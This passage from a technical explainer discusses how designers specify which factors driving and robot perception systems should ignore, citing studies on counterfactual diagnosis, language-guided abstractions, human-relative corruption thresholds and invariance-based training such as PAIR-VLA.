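Labellers judge for drivers in general, but users may want different things from the same robot. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical home robot that crashes when asked to "get my mug". It learned in the factory with ceramic and metal mugs, but this user's mug is glass. The material is irrelevant if the user wants the robot to handle all mugs alike, but if the user thinks of the glass one as a cup, the material determines whether the robot should fetch it.

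Users find it hard to list what matters without help. In a pilot study with five people, none identified the relevant concepts better than chance. Two chose too many because they didn't know what would affect the robot. When the task was to move a flower onto a pan, for instance, they included the colours as well as the shapes. The other three chose too few. When the instruction was to put an object on the blue pan, they listed the goal's colour but not its shape, because they didn't imagine the goal could be anything other than a pan.

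Peng and colleagues therefore have software find a candidate first. The user reports the failure and demonstrates the task once in the same scene. The software then edits the scene, for example by making the mug ceramic or removing the cat, and runs the unchanged policy on each edited version. It looks for the edit that changes the fewest concepts while satisfying

|aₜ′ − aₜ| < ε at every time step t

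where aₜ is the user's action and aₜ′ is the policy's action in the edited scene. This reverses the test for invariance, because the software begins with the output the user wanted and searches for a change that produces it.

If the robot succeeds once the mug is ceramic, the search has shown only that the policy depends on the material. The user then sees the failed and the successful run and says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the software augments the data by copying the demonstration with other materials and the same user actions, then retrains the policy on the copies. If it should, the software doesn't make these copies, because they would teach the robot to ignore something the user cares about.

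The main study had 20 participants, who gave 240 responses to 12 tasks in three simulated environments. In all three, participants identified the concept behind a failure significantly more accurately after seeing the edited run. The gain was largest in the environment with the most concepts, a tabletop robot arm simulation with 29 object shapes and 81 colours. Peng and colleagues call the study a between-subjects comparison, but in the procedure they describe, participants see the edited run after they have already answered once. Some of the gain may therefore come from a second look at the same task.

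Participants also had to recognise when a concept did matter, and in those tasks they correctly rejected the edited run 79% of the time. In the remaining cases, roughly a fifth, they accepted a change that should have affected the behaviour. When a robot is fetching a mug, this mistake probably means that it brings the wrong object, but on a road it could teach a car to ignore something that should make it brake.

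The method assumes that designers already know which concepts can vary and have an editor that can change each one. If nobody thought of transparency, the search can't propose it, and the user can only answer that the cause was something else. The search also tries every possibility, and the software has to run the policy on each edited scene. If a scene has two objects, each with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours, there are 216 single changes and 16,144 pairs of changes. This was feasible in Peng and colleagues' simulators, but they acknowledge that it may not be practical elsewhere.

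A company could adapt the procedure for test cars that carry a safety driver. Suppose a car brakes hard at the shadow of a bridge, and the driver takes over and continues. The driver's actions serve as the demonstration, and the software finds that the car would have continued if the shadow had not been there. An engineer then confirms that shadows should not matter. An engineer should decide this because most questions of this kind, such as how well tyres grip a wet road, depend on physics and can't be settled by a passenger's preferences.

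### Asking a language model before training

Andi Peng also led a project that asks the question before the robot has failed. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, rely on a language model's general knowledge of which objects matter to which tasks. Suppose the request is "bring me a fruit" and the table holds an orange, a brush and a drill. The method has three steps:

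1. Vision software turns the camera image into a list of named objects and their positions.
2. GPT-4 receives the request and a description of the environment, and answers yes or no for each feature. It should keep the orange and drop the brush and the drill.
3. The software converts the answers into a mask in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all other pixels are 0.

The policy learns from the mask alone and never receives the request.

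Peng and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tabletop tasks, with requests such as picking up "something to drink water out of". Policies trained on masks needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary imitation learning, whether GPT-4 or people had chosen the features. In a separate study, 18 participants spent significantly less time correcting GPT-4's choices than choosing the features themselves. The corrections made little difference to the policies' performance, which suggests GPT-4 chose well, although three of the paper's authors had defined which objects counted as correct.

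The simulator supplied perfect object names, which a real robot doesn't have. When the team moved the method to Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the robot completed both of its tasks consistently. Most of the failures they saw occurred when the software found an object but described it poorly, so GPT-4 had to judge an object it couldn't identify.

A wrong "no" is particularly harmful because the mask removes the object completely. If the model labels a parked van as irrelevant to driving along a street, the car gets no information about the van and can't slow down for it. Peng and colleagues also trained policies on the mask together with the original image, which they call a more conservative approach. Such a policy could still respond to the van, but it could also pick up the accidental patterns that the mask was meant to remove. Policies trained either way coped better with new textures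 and distractors than imitation learning with added noise.

The method works only for features that software can outline in the image and people can describe in words. The paper gives relative position as an example of a feature that fits badly. The pavement hidden behind the van is an even harder case, because it doesn't appear in the image and whether it is hidden depends on the relative positions of the car, the van and the pavement.

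### What the request leaves out

A language model can also leave out something that matters because the user never mentioned it. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to throw away a can for a user who would like it to keep away from electronics but hasn't said so. The original method masks out a drill or a laptop on the floor, and the robot may walk over it.

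Their remedy compares the user's demonstrations. In one scene the user walks directly to the bin across a shirt on the floor, and in another walks around a drill. Both scenes produce the same mask, but the user's paths differ by more than a set threshold, so the mask must have removed something that mattered to the user. GPT-4 receives descriptions of both scenes, generates possible explanations for the difference and assigns each a probability. If one explanation is clearly more probable than the others, the software uses it to rebuild the mask. Otherwise, the robot asks the user.

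The version that never asks tended to do better than the original method across nine simulated scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only four, and each policy was tested on only five scenes. In a study, 12 participants found stating a preference in words less effortful and less frustrating than editing a list of features. Policies that used those stated preferences also did better than policies that relied on the model's guess. A Spot robot learned to avoid a laptop after demonstrations that showed only a drill.

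A car's designers could apply the same check to their own list. If the list treats a street the same with or without a parked van, but recorded drivers slow down beside the van, an entry is probably wrong. The check won't find a mistake that the drivers share, for example if they all carelessly pass the van at full speed. It can also raise false alarms when drivers slow down for another reason, such as looking for an address.

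### Recognising the condition first

A model has to detect a condition before it can judge whether the condition matters. Ünal and colleagues tested four vision-language models (models that take both images and text) on ten photographs of each of their 232 ODD concepts. They measured recall, the share of photographs in which the model named the concept the researchers had assigned.

| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather |
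|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The best model overall recognised only 73% of the concepts, and it wasn't the best at recognising weather. Another system that judged relevance perfectly would still miss the concepts the model hadn't recognised. Ünal and colleagues consider this recognition rate too low for use on board a car, where a missed condition could let the system operate in unsafe surroundings. They recommend the models for work such as checking a route in advance, where a person can correct mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

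Recall also doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that named every concept for every photograph would score 1. On a second dataset with fewer, more familiar categories, the researchers counted both misses and false alarms. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 82% of its detections were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its detections were correct. A false alarm could make the car stop for a condition that isn't there, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

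GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the prompt. With one flat list of concepts, recall was 0.40. Dividing the list among five specialised prompts, such as one for signs and one for weather, raised it to 0.59, and detailed reasoning instructions raised it to 0.73. When the researchers instead asked the model to check its own first answer, recall fell to 0.36. A team that uses such a model as a judge would therefore have to keep the prompt constant and test it along with the model.

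### Cost, disagreement and timing

The work of labelling grows with the amount of traffic. If five people each watch every segment once, they spend at least five hours in total on each hour of recording, and their labels apply only to the road users in it. A user gives one demonstration and one answer after a failure, which is little work if failures are rare. A language model can answer many questions cheaply. Combining the 232 concepts with Shinde and colleagues' 21 driving behaviours gives 4,872 questions of the form "does this condition matter to this behaviour?" A person could check all the answers in about 41 hours, at half a minute each. Asking about steering and speed separately would double the work. None of the experiments above tests a model on such questions.

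Disagreement among labellers signals doubt, which the any-one-of-five rule resolves in favour of caution. Two users who disagree about a glass mug, however, may each be right about their own robot. A single yes or no from a language model doesn't show how uncertain the answer is, but the software can also request probabilities, as the method for unspoken preferences does. Peng and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for high-stakes decisions, even though human corrections made little difference in their tests.

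The answers also arrive at different times. Labellers work after the recording but before the car is on sale, so engineers can still use their labels to find a fault. A user's answer comes after the robot has failed, which is acceptable for a dropped mug but not for a collision. A language model can answer before anyone has collected a demonstration. It can also judge objects in a new scene while the robot is working, but then nobody checks the answer before the robot acts on it.

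These methods mostly produce yes-or-no answers, even for factors that vary by degree. Peng and colleagues let a user declare one value of a concept irrelevant, or all of them, but note that a user may want something in between, such as accepting blue and green objects but not red ones. Similarly, a yes-or-no answer about whether to ignore rain doesn't give the rainfall rate above which the agent should stop ignoring it.

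## Setting how much change must be tolerated

A requirement to ignore frost on the camera needs a range. A few crystals at the edge of the image should make no difference, but a solid sheet of frost hides the road from any camera. Designers need a scale to state how much frost the car must tolerate.

The easiest way to measure a change to an image is by the setting of the software that makes it, such as the amount of brightness added. But adding the same amount of brightness can reveal a car in a dark image and wash one out in a bright image. Many alterations also have several settings, and the effect of one depends on the others. Hu and colleagues therefore measured how much worse the altered image looks, and then tested how much worse it can look before people stop recognising what is in it.

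### Measuring change as people see it

Their measure, called visual change or Δv, compares an altered image x′ with the original x:

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. It gives 1 for an image as good as the original and 0 for one that has lost everything. The first line sets the measured change to zero when people could not notice the change, which makes a second formula, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, infinite, or when the change improves the image, which makes VIF exceed 1. Because every tolerated range includes zero, a system has to withstand any change that improves the image, however strong.

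VIF suits changes that weaken the image or add noise to it, such as blur, frost and altered colours. It does not suit geometric changes, such as mounting the camera three centimetres higher, which moves every object in the image without making any of them harder to see.

Δv also doesn't measure how hard an image is to recognise. In one of the paper's examples, a brightness change scores 0.507 and a defocused image scores 0.985, close to the maximum, yet people can still recognise the car in both. Each kind of change therefore needs its own limit.

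### Keeping answers correct and keeping them the same

Hu and colleagues define two requirements for a vision system. Correctness-preservation states that the system should be right at least as often on altered images as on the originals:

m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the share of correct answers, and t_c is the largest change that leaves people's accuracy intact. Prediction-preservation concerns whether the system gives an altered image the same answer as the original, right or wrong:

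s(altered images with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(barely altered images)

The share of unchanged answers is s, and t_p is the largest change that leaves people's answers intact. The comparison uses barely altered images because comparing the originals with themselves would always give 100%. Engineers can check this requirement even on images with no recorded correct answer.

The paper illustrates the difference with three photographs and six copies with altered brightness. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classifies a third of the originals and a third of the copies, so it meets the first requirement. It gives the same answer as for the original on all three of the least altered copies but on only five of the six overall, so it fails the second.

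As this example shows, a classifier that is wrong two times out of three can satisfy correctness-preservation, because the system only has to maintain its own performance on clean images across the range of change set by people's performance. A system that answers "car" to every image would meet both requirements, much as the car that never turns its wheel satisfies the inequality in the first section. Designers therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on clean images.

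Both requirements also concern averages, whereas that inequality had to hold for every allowed change. As in Wiesbrock's railway example, a good average can hide failures. Here it could hide those near the limit, so a car's designers could require each band of Δv to pass separately. Hu and colleagues sampled the settings uniformly, but acknowledge that heavy snow, for instance, matters less in the tropics.

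### Finding where people begin to fail

To find t_c and t_p, the researchers recruited about 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise, and then chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers kept the exposure short to make the comparison with a neural network fair.

The main experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs for each of eight kinds of change. The pairs for each kind covered the whole achievable range of Δv. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, which produced 80,000 answers in total. A smaller experiment covered four of the changes on CIFAR-10, whose images have much lower resolution.

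The researchers then sorted the pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. The threshold is the point where a statistical test detects a drop in people's performance.

| Change | ImageNet, t_c | ImageNet, t_p | CIFAR-10, t_c | CIFAR-10, t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
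| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue levels | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86, but its table gives 0.87 for both. The figures here follow the table.)

The requirement to ignore frost can now be tested. On ImageNet photographs, a classifier's accuracy should not fall under frost up to a Δv of 0.84, and its answers should stay as consistent as they are under minimal frost up to a Δv of 0.91.

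The gap is largest for contrast. People's answers begin to change at 0.28, but their accuracy doesn't fall until 0.77. In between, new errors and corrections must roughly cancel out. Suppose people are right about 90 of 100 original images. If lower contrast turns eight right answers into wrong ones and eight wrong answers into right ones, accuracy is still 90%, but only 84% of the answers are the same. A classifier that has to match people could change its answers in the same way between 0.28 and 0.77, as long as it made no more mistakes overall.

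That gap may not be a stable feature of human vision, however. On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed, and accuracy falls at 0.63, before the answers begin to change at 0.86. The starting level for consistency also comes from the least altered 5% of pairs, which is only about 50 pairs for each kind of change. Different people judged the two images in each pair. Hu and colleagues found that random subsets with 60% of the images gave similar curves, but some similarity was expected because each subset was part of the full set it was compared with.

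The thresholds also depend on the size of the experiment. If people are right about 95% of the originals and an interval contains 100 answers, their accuracy has to fall by about 3.6 percentage points before a one-sided test at the 5% level detects it. With 1,000 answers, a fall of 1.1 points is enough. A larger experiment would therefore tend to find lower thresholds, which would make the requirement easier for the machine to meet. A designer could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a drop matters.

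Thresholds from one set of images may not apply to another. For JPEG compression, the threshold t_c is 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues expect that a threshold can be reused for road scenes from the same area if the cameras have the same resolution and image quality. A car maker that switched cameras might have to repeat the experiment.

### Checking a classifier

The check of ResNet50 for Gaussian noise shows how the test works. The software draws 200 batches of 50 photographs, adds noise within the tolerated range and compares accuracy with and without it. In the paper's results, accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy copies. The shortfall is 0.0045, and its standard deviation is 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, the shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero:

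0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

ResNet50 therefore fails. It also fails on prediction-preservation, where the shortfall is 0.0011 and the standard deviation 0.0045, which gives 0.0085.

With that standard deviation, a model would pass the first check only if it did a full percentage point better on noisy images than on clean ones. A model that is already right 99.53% of the time cannot do that. The spread comes partly from the small batches, so larger batches would make the test easier to pass. ResNet50 would still fail, because its estimated shortfall is above zero even without the margin.

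None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. On ImageNet, accuracy typically fell short by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, while on CIFAR-10 it fell short by 0.8 to 8 points. Several ImageNet models slightly exceeded their target for prediction-preservation, but not by enough to reach 95% confidence. Larger batches might have let some of them pass.

Existing benchmarks alter images at five preset strengths, so they would have given different results. The ImageNet version does not reach the limit of what people tolerate for noise, defocus blur and frost, and it exceeds that limit for brightness. The benchmarks also rank models differently. For JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, one model came second of seven on the benchmark but last on prediction-preservation. Some of the other ranking changes mean little, since the ImageNet models often differ by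 a tenth of a percentage point.

### Should a machine see whatever a person sees?

Hu and colleagues argue that a machine that takes over a human task should at least cope with changes that don't affect people. They acknowledge that this standard may seem too hard for current systems, but retain it to keep the comparison fair. They suggest that training on suitably altered images might enable models to meet it.

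Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, followed this up with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 16 categories of object. Instead of a single threshold, they compared people and models over the whole range of Δv, using the index

1 − L / H

where H is the area under the curve of people's accuracy and L is the area by which that curve lies above the model's. A value of 1 means that people never lead. No model matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. Retraining on altered images helped, raising a standard ResNet-50's index for frost from 0.52 to 0.69. That supports the suggestion that training can narrow the gap, though it did not close it.

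The human standard can be too low. With Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. Other sensors can also detect what people cannot see, as radar does in the dark. If the requirement covered only conditions that people can handle, a car could ignore information it has, so designers should treat the human limit as a minimum and require the car to tolerate larger changes where its sensors allow it.

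Matching human performance is also not always safe enough. Drivers crash in fog, and a car whose perception is no better than theirs could crash too. Beyond t_c, the requirements set no standard for the system's accuracy even though the car is still moving, so the operational design domain has to address driving in those conditions.

The participants also got only a 200-millisecond glimpse, while drivers watch a moving scene and can look again. Drivers would probably tolerate more blur or frost than the participants did, so for driving the thresholds may be more lenient than the slogan "if a human can see it, so should your system" implies.

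A network can meet the standard without seeing as people do. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, whose experimental design both studies adapted, found that networks trained on one type of distortion beat people on that type but did extremely poorly on others. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Do machines fail like humans?*, caution that matching people's accuracy does not guarantee reaching decisions the way they do. Passing a test on frost is therefore weak evidence that a network can handle sleet, even if people find the two equally easy. In Shen and colleagues' data, people coped about equally well with four kinds of noise, but when the noise was heavy, the networks did worse with Gaussian than with uniform noise. One human experiment could set the threshold for all four kinds, but engineers would still have to test the network on each.

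### From recognising a car to avoiding it

A driving system also has to locate the car it recognises. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the requirements to object detection by splitting the task in two:

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of classifying what was located

A detector that meets separate requirements for locating and classifying objects also meets the requirement for the whole task, although the reverse may not hold. Checking the two separately can reveal differences that don't appear in a single score. For example, two detectors of people both had an average precision of 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they satisfied each requirement, one scored 0.77 for locating people and 0.84 for classifying them, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73.

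*Reliability Requirements*, a page of the project's supplement, explains how the human limits combine. If people's precision and recall begin to fall at different values of Δv, the lower value is the limit, and the whole task takes the lowest limit among its parts. So far, the human experiments on detection have covered only frost and brightness, according to *Human Experiment*, another page of the supplement.

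Many changes that matter in use involve neither blur nor noise. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (2026) concerns cameras that stop a saw when a hand comes near the blade. Its tool paints gloves, sawdust or glare into an image, guided by the operational design domain, and records how the detector responds. Δv is little help with a glove, which changes what is in the image but not how sharp it is. Designers would have to state the range of gloves to be tolerated as a list rather than a number.

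Whether a car crashes depends partly on how its detector's misses are spaced, which a requirement on average accuracy does not capture. In the driving example of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its tracking software remembers the vehicle through short gaps in detection but loses it after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. Suppose two detectors each miss 14 of 140 images, so both detect the vehicle 90% of the time. If one misses every tenth image, the tracker never loses the vehicle, but if the other misses 14 in a row, the car crashes.

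Designers can instead start with the accidents they want to prevent and work out how often the vision system may fail. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for aircraft that must detect certain signs while taxiing. It analyses what could go wrong and derives a limit of 2 in 10,000 on the average probability of missing a sign during one taxi operation. The software confirms a sign only after enough detections in a series of images, so this limit determines how often it may miss the sign in a single image.

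Suppose an agent must detect a traffic sign in at least six of ten images to confirm it, and that misses are independent. If the agent misses the sign in 6% of single images, it fails to confirm about 1.5 signs in 10,000, which is acceptable. If it misses 10%, it fails to confirm about 16. Designers could then set the limit for fog at the density where the single-image miss rate passes roughly 6%, whether or not people can still read the sign. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because fog that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

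### Limits in millimetres and metres

An operational design domain usually states its limits in physical units, such as the rain rates in millimetres per hour that Skoglund and colleagues show. Regulators and weather services can understand these limits without knowing anything about the car's software. Δv is closer to what a vision system must handle, but weather reports don't include it, and the car can't calculate it on the road because the calculation needs a clean image of the same scene.

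Software can try to estimate the damage from the altered image alone. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of deliberately degraded driving videos, includes a baseline model for this, but the model responds only weakly to sensor noise, JPEG compression and defocus blur. These three changes also have the highest human thresholds in the table above. Changes that barely affect people may also be hard for a monitor to detect, though the evidence is thin because the videos come from two recording sessions.

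A car can stay within a limit on a physical quantity only if it can measure that quantity, so it has to estimate visibility just as it has to estimate the rain rate. Visibility is the more convenient of the two because designers can derive its limit from the braking formula. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car travelling at 25 m/s whose brakes act after half a second needs about 92 metres to stop. If it can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead, it has to slow to about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h.

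Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance over which fog leaves 5% of the light or contrast, which is not the same as the distance at which a particular car detects an obstacle. In even fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. When visibility is 100 metres, a vehicle 20 metres ahead keeps 55% of its contrast, while one 92 metres ahead keeps about 6%, which may be too little for a detector. A single value of Δv for the whole image would also combine the near vehicle, which is easy to see, with the distant one, which the car must detect to stop in time.

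Designers can find the detection distance by testing the car's own software. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) stress-tested a perception system in simulation to help define its operational design domain. In one run, a tree partly covered a stop sign in extreme weather. The average confidence of several models rose and fell erratically as the car approached, so there was no single distance from which the system detected the sign reliably. Designers have to restrict the car's speed and permitted weather to what the system can handle in such tests. No speed limit based on detection distance would be enough in conditions like those in the stop sign run, so designers would have to exclude them.

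## Training an agent to ignore a listed factor

Once designers have stated a factor, a range and an output, engineers have to train the policy to meet the requirement. They most often use data augmentation, in which they alter a recorded observation o to g(o) and train the policy to take o's correct action a when it receives g(o). For the rural road, they might paint raindrops onto a dry frame and keep the recorded steering angle.

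This produces invariance because the policy has to come close to the same answer on both frames:

d(π(g(o)), π(o)) ≤ d(π(g(o)), a) + d(π(o), a)

If the policy's output is within a quarter of a degree of the recorded angle on both the original and the altered frame, the two outputs differ by at most half a degree, which would satisfy the invented steering requirement in the first section. But the recorded angle must also be the right action for the altered frame. If an engineer flips the frame from left to right, for example, a left-hand bend becomes a right-hand bend, and keeping the same steering angle would train the car to leave the road.

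Changing a listed factor often leaves the correct steering angle unchanged. In *Improving Robustness of Learning-based Autonomous Steering Using Adversarial Images*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) altered real driving images with blur, noise, lens distortion and shifts in colour and brightness, none of which moves the road. In each round of training, they picked the strength of each alteration that hurt the network most and retrained on those images together with the originals. They measured accuracy as the share of outputs within a set distance of the recorded steering angle, averaged over six distances. Accuracy rose by up to 48% over their baselines, and by up to 29% on simulated snow, fog and frost that the network had not seen in training.

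### Painted snow and the recorded speed

Suppose an engineer paints snow onto a frame recorded at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a straight, dry road. The correct steering angle stays the same, but the correct speed is lower. With an illustrative friction coefficient of 0.2 for snow, the car would need about 160 metres to brake to a stop, compared with 45 on the dry road. To stop within 45 metres, it would have to slow to about 13 m/s (48 km/h). Keeping the recorded speed as the training target would therefore train the car to drive through snow at 90 km/h.

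Real snowy recordings in the same training set may not correct this. A network that minimises squared error learns the average answer for frames it can't tell apart. If the set contains nine frames with painted snow at 25 m/s for every real snowy frame at 13 m/s, and the network can't tell the two kinds apart, it learns to drive at 23.8 m/s.

More realistic snow does not solve the problem. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to turn sunny driving footage into footage of bad weather, including tyre splashes and moving wipers. They warn that changing a lane or a vehicle would invalidate the original driving labels, so they reward the model when the outlines of lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the generated video overlap with those in the original. This protects labels that describe the contents of the scene, but the right speed can change even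 if every outline stays in place.

*muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap. Its software calculates the depth of water or snow from the precipitation, uses that depth to set the road's appearance and friction, and then simulates how the car brakes. The camera in the finished video moves with the simulated car. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared the forward progress visible in videos from muSync-GS and three ordinary video editors with the progress computed by CarSim, a vehicle simulator. The editors had errors of 0.086 to 0.127 on a normalised scale, while muSync-GS had an error of 0.004. The comparison favours muSync-GS, since it had been calibrated on other CarSim cases and the editors were not built to change the car's motion. But it does confirm that editing a video's appearance leaves the car's original motion largely unchanged.

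A physically correct video may still have the wrong label for a driving policy. The software takes the initial speed and the brake pressure as inputs, so it shows what happens when a driver brakes in a given way on snow. If the driver brakes too late, the video shows a realistic slide past the stopping point. A policy that copies the driver would learn to brake too late, so somebody also has to supply the speed or braking that the snow requires.

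A simpler remedy is to keep only the label that remains valid. Mallak and Maalouf describe a training loss with separate terms for steering and throttle:

L = λ_θ · MSE(steering) + λ_g · MSE(throttle)

MSE is the mean squared error, and the two λs are weights. An engineer could set λ_g to zero for painted snow, so those frames train only the steering. The policy would then have to learn how fast to drive on snow from real recordings or from calculated labels.

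### Random scenes and worst-case weather

Engineers can change more in a simulator than in a recording. In domain randomisation, they train a robot in simulated scenes with random textures, lighting, camera positions and objects, hoping that the real world will fall within that variety. They can also move the object the robot has to grasp, because the simulator can check whether the robot succeeds in the new scene. Engineers don't specify which changes should affect the robot's action, so the policy has to learn this from its successes and failures.

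Weather is harder to vary because no simple formula turns a sunny photograph into a snowy one. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, used generative networks to learn such changes from unlabelled images. Their model G(x, δ) takes an image x and a setting δ, which might range from a dusting of snow to a blizzard. They then trained an image classifier with weights w on the worst setting for each image:

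min over w of E[ max over δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss, y is the original label, and E is the average over the training data. On some sets of altered ImageNet photographs, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points higher than with baseline methods.

The label y stays correct in their example because a street sign is the same sign in snow. If y were the recorded speed, a policy that correctly slows down more in deeper snow would move further from y, so its loss would be largest in a blizzard. The worst-case search would then select the blizzard and train the policy not to slow down there.

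### Training on pairs of scenes

Peng and colleagues' *What to Ignore, What to React*, which defined visual robustness by invariance and sensitivity together, makes both properties terms in the training objective. Their method, PAIR-VLA, fine-tunes existing robot policies that take an image and an instruction and output arm movements. A simulated arm has to put a target object on a plate while a distracting object lies on the table.

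The baseline is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that uses rewards to improve a policy in small steps. The reward depends on whether the arm grasps and places the object, not on whether the arm ignores the tablecloth. PAIR-VLA therefore adds two altered views of each observation o.

The task-preserving view keeps the relevant objects and replaces everything else:

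o_keep = m ⊙ o + (1 − m) ⊙ b

The mask m is 1 for pixels that belong to the robot, the target or the plate, and 0 elsewhere. The image b shows an empty scene with a randomly chosen background, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The resulting image contains no distracting object and usually shows a different tabletop. For the task-altering view, o_alter, the simulator shifts and turns the target, then renders the scene again.

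The two training terms compare the policy's action distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL:

L_inv = E[ KL( π(o) ‖ π(o_keep) ) ]

L_sens = −E[ min( c, KL( π(o) ‖ π(o_alter) ) ) ]

and the combined loss is

L = L_PPO + α L_inv + β L_sens

Training lowers L. Lowering L_inv brings the first pair of distributions together, which trains the policy to act in a cluttered scene as it would on a clear table. Lowering L_sens pushes the second pair apart until their divergence reaches the cap c. The weights α and β set the strength of each term. During each update, the software holds the distribution for the altered view fixed.

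Suppose the arm can only reach left or right, and reaches left with 90% probability in the original scene. If that falls to 60% with a new tabletop, the divergence is 0.23. If it falls to 20% when the target moves, the divergence is 1.15, which is capped at 0.8, the limit Peng and colleagues used for one policy. With that policy's weights, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the two terms add 0.23 − 0.16 = 0.07 to the loss. Further training could reduce this by making the arm respond less to the tabletop, but a larger response to the moved target would not reduce it.

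Peng and colleagues tested two policies with unfamiliar textures, lighting, target positions and distracting objects. Average success rose from 77.90% to 87.00% for OpenVLA and from 46.25% to 62.87% for π0.5. They also tested each term separately for π0.5.

| Test condition | PPO | With L_inv | With L_sens | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 63.5% | 72.9% | 64.0% | 80.2% |
| New lighting | 28.5% | 44.6% | 33.5% | 51.7% |
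| New target position | 56.5% | 67.9% | 53.3% | 69.4% |
| More clutter | 36.5% | 50.0% | 41.1% | 50.2% |
| Average | 46.3% | 58.9% | 48.0% | 62.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the invariance term. Peng and colleagues call the gain from the sensitivity term alone "consistent", but success with new target positions fell by three points when only that term was added. The fall may be chance, but it gives no sign that the sensitivity term alone helps with moved targets. Each success rate comes from three runs of 128 attempts each, so the standard error is about 2.5 points for rates near 50%.

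The lighting result is more surprising, because lighting stayed fixed throughout training, including in the pairs. Success under 20 new lighting settings still rose by 23 points for π0.5 and by 8 for OpenVLA. Perhaps a policy that relies less on the tabletop is also less affected when light changes the tabletop's appearance. However, π0.5 still failed almost half the time under the new lighting.

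In a separate experiment, the task-preserving view showed the same scene from another camera angle. Training covered rotations of up to 20 degrees, and within that range π0.5 succeeded about 70% of the time with or without the extra terms. At 24 degrees, it succeeded 38% of the time with them and 28% without. The extra terms helped outside the trained range, but success with them still fell by almost half.

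### What the mask assumes

The mask specifies that the robot, the target and the plate are relevant and that everything else is background. Suppose a glass stands between the arm and the target. The task-preserving view deletes the glass, and L_inv then trains the arm to make the same movement whether or not the glass is there. The task reward may counteract this if knocking over the glass makes the attempt fail, but not if the arm can break the glass and still deliver the object.

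A mask that keeps only moving vehicles, lane markings and signs would delete the parked van and the sheen on wet asphalt, both of which affect how fast the agent should drive. Designers would therefore need a different mask for each output, and should apply L_inv to the steering and speed distributions separately.

Peng and colleagues took perfect masks from the simulator. They suggest that segmentation software, which outlines objects in images, could supply approximate masks in the real world, but they have not tested this. If the software missed the target, the "task-preserving" view would omit it, and training would encourage the arm to ignore the target.

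### When a policy ignores too much

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a change to an image a nuisance if an ideal judge would give the same answer afterwards, and semantic if the judge's answer would change. A classifier is too sensitive if a nuisance changes its output, which is the usual robustness problem. It is too invariant if a semantic change leaves its output the same, which is the problem they studied.

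"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" examines what a network ignores by using one that can run backwards, from its outputs to the image. The outputs are split into z_s, which determines the classification, and z_n, which the classifier doesn't use. Combining z_s from one photograph with z_n from another and running the network backwards produced an image that looked like the second photograph. The network gave this image exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first photograph. A related attack also worked on a standard network.

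Ordinary training permits this because a network needs only enough information to predict the training labels. Since the reversible network loses no information, the information that an image x carries about its label y splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

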